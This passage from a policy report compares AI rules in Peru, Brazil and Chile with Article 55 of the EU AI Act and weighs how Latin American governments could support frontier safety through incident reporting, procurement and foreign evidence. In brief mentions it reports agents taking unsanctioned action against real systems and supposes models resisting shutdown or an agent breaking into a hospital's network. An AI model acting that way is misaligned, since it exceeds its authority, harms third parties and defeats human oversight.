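The only Peruvian provisions counted in the mapping are a few prohibitions in a binding criminal statute. Peru has no definition of general-purpose AI and no duty to evaluate a model, assess its systemic risk or report an incident.

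The mapping understates how much AI law Peru has. It apparently excludes the country's 2025 regulation, since it describes Peru as relying only on absolute bans, and the regulation's ban on live face recognition has many exceptions. The regulation covers AI in general and does not define general-purpose AI, whereas several very similar European bans are counted because they belong to an act that does. The mapping is still accurate about Peru on frontier models, because the regulation has no separate duties for general-purpose models.

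### How far to trust the mapping

The mapping's four areas and its definition of general-purpose AI draw on the EU's AI Act, the OECD and a set of G7 commitments on advanced AI. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's high coverage. A country that addressed the same dangers in another way, such as strict liability for any damage a model causes, might appear to have done nothing.

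The sample includes twelve instruments only because they define generative AI, which could have biased the results towards rules on outputs and uses. The main pattern remained when the researchers removed them.

The team had no fluent Korean reader and relied on AI-assisted translation with expert checks, so the Korean provisions are worth rechecking. An AI model also helped extract 471 of the 587 records, including the confirmed absences, although a researcher checked each one. The counts show how many sections of a text deal with a subject, but they don't measure how strict those sections are or how they are enforced.

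The Chilean data contain at least one discrepancy. The mapping records a definition of general-purpose AI in Chile's only instrument and cites the bill of May 2024, but none of the 25 definitions in Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024) covers it. The mapping may be based on a later version.

The sample includes only three Latin American countries, which the researchers did not choose at random, so it can't show what Colombia, Mexico or Argentina require. It ends on 30 July 2026.

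### The two bills beside Article 55

The table compares Article 55 with Brazil's Senate text and Chile's original bill. The Chilean column shows the nearest provisions, since that bill has no article on general-purpose models.

| Question | Article 55 of the AI Act | Brazil's Senate text | Chile's 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose and generative AI; developers and users of high-risk systems | Providers and other operators of high-risk systems |
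| What triggers the duty? | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Possible serious harm to fundamental rights, or a high-risk use | A high-risk use, from a list the ministry would write later |
| What must the company test or assess? | The model itself, including by adversarial testing | Systemic risk; for high-risk systems, the impact on rights | The system's risks in its declared purpose |
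| Who receives the result? | The AI Office receives incident reports and can demand test records | Sector regulators, in cases that later rules would define | Nobody automatically; the data protection agency can ask |
| What is the maximum penalty? | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | 50 million reais per violation, or 2% of revenue in Brazil | 10,000 UTM |

Brazil's bill comes closest to Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Schwab and colleagues list the bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria as the only texts outside the EU that would require providers to assess systemic risk, evaluate their systems and report incidents. Chile's bill would make incident reporting voluntary, so the description fits Brazil's bill better.

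The Senate text defines a general-purpose AI system by its training data and the range of tasks it can perform, including tasks its developer did not plan for. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the text defines systemic risk as significant harm that general-purpose or generative AI could do to individual and social fundamental rights. This definition does not depend on computing power or on how a model compares with the most advanced ones.

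Brazil's definition of systemic risk would cover different models from the European one. An image generator far below the European threshold could carry systemic risk in Brazil if people widely used it to humiliate women. A frontier model that could help design a pathogen should qualify too, because Brazil's constitution lists health and security among social rights. But a regulator would have to make that argument, whereas European guidance names biological incidents directly. A developer reading the Brazilian definition would be more likely to think first of discrimination and privacy.

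The bill's main tool for assessing high-risk systems, the algorithmic impact assessment, has the same emphasis. It must weigh the system's risks and benefits for fundamental rights and describe the measures to reduce harm and how well they work. Companies can choose their own methods. Such an assessment would suit hiring software well but would be a poor test of a model's dangerous abilities.

Companies would report incidents to the competent authority, but Article 42 leaves the deadline to sector regulators, which have not set one. Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty without a deadline is hard to enforce, since a company can never be clearly late. The EU has a milder form of this problem, because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

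Chile's original bill places few duties on companies that only supply models. Suppose a bank in Santiago builds a loan-scoring system on a Californian company's model. The bill classes the company as a "technology provider", a category that includes suppliers of pre-trained models. But it places its duties on "operators", which it defines to exclude technology providers. The Californian company would only have to help the bank, where appropriate, to switch off or withdraw a system that broke the rules.

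If the company offered its own chatbot to Chileans, it would be a provider, and therefore an operator. But an ordinary chatbot would probably count as limited risk, so the company's main duty would be to tell people they are talking to a machine. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia also exempted free and open-source components unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system. Many downloadable models could use this exemption.

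Both bills conditionally exempt research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. They could still require test results before a product is sold, but they would do little to constrain a developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally.

The later version of Chile's bill provides a slightly stronger legal basis for regulating models. The article of the bill that Amunátegui and colleagues quote counts developing and testing a system as "use", and it defines high-risk uses partly by what could happen if a system fails or someone uses it improperly. The data protection agency could therefore argue that building a model with obvious potential for misuse is a high-risk use. A court might well reject this broad reading, especially in a case about a fine.

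The later version has a weaker definition of a serious incident. The 2024 bill included malfunctions that could have killed someone or disrupted critical infrastructure. This would have covered near misses, which no jurisdiction in the mapping requires companies to report by law. In the version that reached the Senate, an incident must cause harm.

Amunátegui and colleagues, who are critics of the bill, offer the most developed Chilean proposal for rules on models. Their training standards would require developers to keep reasonable records, provide information and run tests in proportion to foreseeable harm. Courts could shift the burden of proof to a company that failed to keep such records or destroyed technical evidence.

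These duties would reach further up the supply chain than the government's bill. Unlike Article 55, they mainly address unlawful or biased training data and rely on civil courts to award compensation after someone has suffered harm. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary faults, but it is less useful against a catastrophe, when the damage may exceed what a company could pay.

### Why risk tiers travel more easily

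Schwab and colleagues find that, outside Korea, countries have taken up the AI Act's high-risk category, but none has adopted its category of general-purpose AI models by name. This is partly because the EU's 2021 draft, as Amunátegui and colleagues point out, did not anticipate generative AI. Brazil's jurists and the writer of Chile's first AI bill worked from that draft, so they had risk tiers to copy but no rules on general-purpose models.

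Timing can't be the whole explanation. Boric's government used a later European text that contained duties for developers of foundation models, but left those duties out. Peru issued its regulation more than a year after the EU adopted the final Act, which includes rules on general-purpose models.

Rules on uses are also easier for existing institutions to apply. A bank in Lima, for example, is already licensed and inspected. The mapping lists 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, and 113 of them existed before they took on that role. Risk tiers give such bodies more of the kind of work they already do. Enforcing a duty on model developers requires an institution that can question a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou and understand its answers. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

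The harms are also more familiar. Discrimination, fraud and child sexual abuse were illegal long before generative AI, and legislators can extend existing laws to cover it. They have no comparable domestic law for a model that resists being shut down. Schwab and colleagues find that prohibitions are most common where older laws already cover the conduct, and rare for the most catastrophic risks.

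Copying Article 55 also gives a drafter less usable detail than copying the list of high-risk uses. A rule that classifies hiring software as high-risk means much the same in Spanish as in English, and a labour inspector can recognise the product. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate a model with state-of-the-art methods but doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is too dangerous. The EU leaves much of that detail to a separate Code of Practice. Tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do matter greatly for weapons risks, but they appear in only two of the 101 instruments, the EU's Code and a British description of how the government tests models.

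These governments may simply want rules on how AI is used. Wrongful arrests through facial recognition are already a problem in Brazil, and legislators can reasonably deal with them before a danger that has not yet materialised. Schwab and colleagues also warn against treating such rules as failed attempts to regulate models.

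## What Latin American rules can add to global frontier safety standards

Latin American legislators may have good reasons to regulate uses of AI first. Some analysts think countries without a frontier developer can also help make frontier models safer, while others think these countries waste their influence by trying.

### The case that the region's laws matter

Brazil has more than 200 million people, and most developers would rather file a safety report than lose them as customers. If Brazil, Mexico and Colombia set the same condition for selling a model, a developer that refused would lose all three markets. President Emmanuel Macron of France supported such conditions at a November 2026 summit in Barbados, saying that companies should have to accept shared safety principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

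The region also has votes, since Latin American and Caribbean states make up about a sixth of the UN's members, and the UN is paying more attention to AI. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 111 of the countries that took part had never joined an international discussion of AI before. A government that already ran a reporting system could tell them how much it cost and what the reports showed.

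Developers would also find it harder to slant their test results if several regulators received them. If a developer told EU regulators that its model cannot plan a cyberattack, but told Brazilian regulators that it sometimes can, regulators who compared the two reports would notice the contradiction.

Finally, Latin American laws could serve as a partial backup for rules elsewhere. The EU has already postponed part of its AI Act. California and New York have frontier laws in effect, as Koonin notes in a paper for the Hoover Institution, but the US federal government wants to override state rules on frontier development, according to the legal forum Just Security. If the EU and the states both weakened their rules, developers might stop producing safety evidence unless another large market still required it.

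### Leicht's case against

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that none of this gives such countries power over developers. His argument has three steps:

1. A safety condition on selling a model amounts to a rule on how the developer builds it, because a developer is unlikely to build a wholly separate product for one market.
2. The US government will therefore treat the condition as foreign control of an American industry. When a duty becomes burdensome, the developer can ask Washington for help, and the smaller country will probably back down.
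3. This resistance now comes early. The GDPR grew out of technical work by mid-level officials when few politicians were watching, but AI is a prominent issue everywhere.

Leicht also sees drawbacks in trying. A government has limited influence in Washington, and if it uses that influence to promote frontier safety, most of the benefit goes to other countries. The attempt also hurts American safety advocates, because opponents accuse them of importing European rules.

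Leicht thinks these governments should prepare for the models that others build. He expects criminals to exploit rich countries whose governments are slow to adopt defences, and the same could happen in São Paulo or Santiago. He also worries that AI might replace local workers, and that the money once paid in wages would go to American companies that the local government cannot easily tax. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that countries without frontier models by default take on the risks and capture few of the benefits. In a separate summary of that interview, Reed reports that Leicht wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, far more than any Latin American government could afford.

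Leicht's argument is strong for duties that would force a developer to change a model. The United States has imposed tariffs on Brazil partly over digital rules that cost American companies much less than retraining a model would. But it depends on the duty being a burden. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is "a very effective implementation tool", and a developer would be unlikely to complain to the White House about a request for a copy of a report it has already written.

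Supporters of Latin American rules therefore face a dilemma, because a duty light enough to survive American pressure may add little to safety. Leicht makes this point about Europe. He suspects that its Code achieves little more than California's SB 53.

### The reply: testing and reporting systems

Schwab and colleagues accept that countries without a frontier developer cannot individually write treaties that bind the big laboratories, but they think these countries can build the "operational machinery" around international agreements, such as definitions, test methods and channels for reporting incidents. They argue that a country can fill many gaps in its own law before governments agree on which model capabilities to ban.

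The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* takes a similar view of Australia. It says middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development but can convene talks, draft standards and give them legitimacy.

A more pessimistic view, which Schwab and colleagues attribute to Chatham House, is that real coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where institutions already exist to build on. This is one of the better arguments for starting now, because a ministry that had never received an incident report would struggle to set up a reporting system during a crisis.

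The reply leaves much of Leicht's argument unanswered, since a reporting channel doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. The case for reporting channels is strongest where a country can learn something that regulators in Brussels and California would miss. A UN scientific panel recommends that countries test models in their own languages, because models can be less safe in many of them. The regional language observatory that civil society groups have proposed could run these tests in Guaraní and Quechua, and developers might well welcome the results.

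### Access to consumers

A government can make safety evidence a condition of selling a model. It could also require a way to cut off the model in an emergency. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have such a "kill switch" and said it "has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

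A developer can withdraw from a market, and would do so if complying with the rules cost more than it earns there. If it makes $60 million a year in profit in Chile, it will probably pay $1 million to file documents and name a local representative, but it will not pay $80 million to retrain a model for Chile alone. A group of countries where the developer makes a combined $400 million in profit could ask for more, provided that none of them made a separate deal.

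Developers may also come to have less to lose by withdrawing. In May 2026, Leicht predicted in *Threading the Needle* that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". If developers cannot serve every customer who wants their best models, they lose little by skipping a country with demanding rules. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to insist on access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. A government that uses its influence this way may have less left for safety demands.

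To use this leverage, a regulator would need lawyers and a few engineers who could read an evaluation report and notice what was missing. It would not need to run the tests itself.

### Public procurement

Governments buy AI for courts, tax offices and hospitals, and can write safety terms into the contracts. Without a new law, a health ministry could require the supplier to hand over test results, report incidents and let the ministry test the model on its own cases.

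Brazilian courts must report generative AI failures within 72 hours, but developers don't have to report anything. Procurement could close this gap if every court's contract required the supplier to investigate reported faults and check whether other customers were affected. The court in Recife that exposed a protected witness would then learn what its supplier found.

A developer can decline to bid for a government contract and still sell to the public, so the government has little leverage unless the contract is large. Many governments also buy through a reseller or cloud company, which may not have the developer's test records, so the contract would have to require the intermediary to obtain them. One central team could write standard clauses for every ministry, but it would need at least one specialist who could judge the quality of the evidence.

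### Data centres and electricity

A company that builds a large data centre needs land, a grid connection and often a tax break, and the government can attach conditions to each. It could require the company to protect model weights strongly against theft, check the identity of large customers, and report security breaches promptly.

Before construction, a company can take its plans to a neighbouring country that requires less. Once the company has built, it cannot move the building, so a government that adds conditions at that stage may get its way once, but it will frighten off the next investor. Governments would do better to agree on minimum conditions with their neighbours and put them in the first permit.

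These conditions affect only what happens in the data centre. Its owner may be a cloud company with no say in how its customers train their models, and a developer can train in Texas and use a Chilean site only to answer users' requests. Inspectors would need expertise in cybersecurity and physical security, which is easier to find than expertise in evaluating frontier models.

Leicht thinks that countries important to the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development, though he calls using it economically suicidal. Latin America has no comparable role in that supply chain.

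### Incident reports

A government could require developers to report serious harm their models cause to people in its territory, and to send it any reports they file abroad about models they sell locally. This is probably the easiest demand to win. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast and accurate reporting systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman's statement would make it hard for OpenAI to justify leaving Brazil over a reporting requirement.

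The greater danger is that a developer who fears lawsuits or bad publicity may decide that an incident was not serious enough to report. Public databases would not reliably catch the omission. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but much of what goes wrong never becomes public. Schwab and colleagues report that, in ten evaluation runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

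The regulator would need people on call who could judge how urgent a report is and warn banks or hospitals. National cybersecurity agencies such as Chile's ANCI already do similar work.

### Two risks of copying

Countries that copy a foreign law may keep rules that the foreign legislature has since changed. Brazil's bill still contains a high-risk use that the EU dropped before adopting the AI Act. A fixed computing threshold would do more damage. If a country wrote 10^25 operations into a statute and training methods became twice as efficient each year, a model trained at that threshold could be matched three years later with an eighth of the computation. The new model would fall well below the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold, but a Latin American regulator could amend its own only if the local statute allowed it.

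A statute could instead adopt the EU's threshold "as amended", but the EU could then change the country's law without a local vote, and courts might object. It seems better to let a local regulator set the threshold, publish its reasons and review the number every year.

The other risk is a duty that nobody enforces. Okolo and Raji cite critics who warn that European rules may not fit the enforcement capacity of poorer countries, and Chile's long wait for a data protection agency supports their concern. An unenforced law can be worse than none, because only careful companies pay to comply and the public assumes that someone is checking. A government could also punish a company it dislikes by suddenly enforcing a duty it had ignored.

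Chile's case also shows that if a law's duties do not start until a new agency exists, a government can delay them by failing to appoint the agency's board. A law should name an existing body to receive reports from the first day, even if a specialised agency takes over later.

### A law that accepts foreign evidence

A country could avoid much of the expense of model-level rules by asking for evidence that developers already produce for Europe or California. In Brazil, such a law might work as follows:

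1. **Scope.** It covers developers that sell a frontier model in Brazil, directly or through a cloud company. The regulator sets the threshold.
2. **Evidence.** At release, the developer files the documents it has prepared elsewhere. These might include the transparency report that California requires and the risk report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office.
3. **Gaps.** A developer with no such documents files equivalent evidence, or states which dangerous abilities it did not test for.
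4. **Incidents.** The developer reports serious harm in Brazil within 72 hours. It also forwards reports it makes to foreign authorities about the same model.
5. **Near misses.** The developer can report these without risking a fine for the fault it discloses.
6. **Penalties.** The regulator can fine developers for late reports and false statements.

California and the EU define serious incidents differently, so the incident form needs some care. Brazil could accept either form and add a few questions, such as who in Brazil was harmed and whether the damage is reversible. According to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, neither system lets a regulator escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

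Suppose a company in São Paulo uses an AI agent to check invoices, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in Recife. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act would not require anyone to tell Brazil. A Brazilian rule could require the developer to tell the country's regulator, within three days of finding out, which model was involved, what the agent did and whether other customers use the same settings. The regulator could then warn other hospitals and its counterparts in Bogotá and Santiago.

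Brazil's law should require the evidence itself, so that the duty to provide it remains even if the foreign rule that first produced it changes. If the law required only proof of compliance with EU law, the Brazilian duty would disappear when the EU repealed its own.

### Cost, sovereignty and trade

The law would cost little to administer. If fifteen developers each filed documents for four models a year, and an expert spent five working days on each model, the regulator would need 300 working days, or fewer than two full-time staff. Keeping one person on call at all hours would take about five more. Recruiting these experts may be harder than funding their salaries, because AI companies also want to hire them.

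Its benefits would be modest too. Brazil would gain nothing by collecting California's reports, which are already public. Brazil would benefit from the incident reports, the unpublished European documents and the penalty for lying to a Brazilian authority. Leicht could fairly answer that none of this makes a developer build a safer model. But it would help Brazil prepare for misuse, which he recommends.

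Foreigners would still decide to some extent what developers test, and critics who care about sovereignty will object to that. But the regulator could refuse evidence it found inadequate and add tests in Portuguese or Indigenous languages. Macron told the General Assembly that countries must build the capacity to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Reading other people's test results is a slow way to build that capacity, but a country with no evaluators can start there.

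The most serious objection is about trade. In the same debate, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Washington could call the law discriminatory, as it could almost any rule on frontier models. Brazil could reply that it demands no new safety tests, no source code and no changes to a model, and that it accepts American and European evidence on the same terms. It should also avoid naming California in the statute, because the federal government might see that as taking sides in its dispute with the states. These precautions would weaken a complaint under Section 301 but could not prevent one.

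The law would also do little about open-weight developers with no business in Brazil, though the regulator could ask cloud companies that host their models to report incidents.

### Latin America in the safety initiatives of 2026

Latin American governments have been largely absent from the year's main declarations on frontier safety.

| Initiative | What it seeks | Latin American governments |
|---|---|---|
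| Founding of WAICO, July | Shared technical standards and cooperation | Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, shared incident reports | None among the 20 countries represented on 21 September |
| Paris Call, November | A common framework for evaluation, independent checks, early warnings | None among the nine signatories listed on 10 November |
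| UN call for a global framework, November | Shared safety measures, common testing, independent oversight | No formal answer on the public record by 5 December |

The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is on the website of Finland's president. Spain, Kenya and South Africa were among its first supporters, so countries without a frontier developer could take part.

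Six countries signed the Paris Call on 9 November, and others could still join, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Macron counted 18 leaders two weeks later, so a Latin American government may have joined by then.

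Signing the Paris Call would not oblige a country to do much. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the agreement lacks force. But the wording would help a government that wanted to accept foreign evidence, because signatories promise to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, so it would be awkward for them to oppose a Brazilian law that recognised European standards.

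The UN's proposed multilateral framework for managing AI risks may suit Brazil better, since Brazil and its BRICS partners want the UN at the centre of AI governance. Secretary-General António Guterres called for the framework at the Barbados summit on 23 November and asked governments to develop it within a year. He also wants countries to share information about near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados co-hosted the summit and belongs to CELAC, as do the Latin American states.

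Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate. Latin American governments that want to influence the framework could propose incident reporting in those talks, even if their legislatures have not yet voted on their own AI bills.
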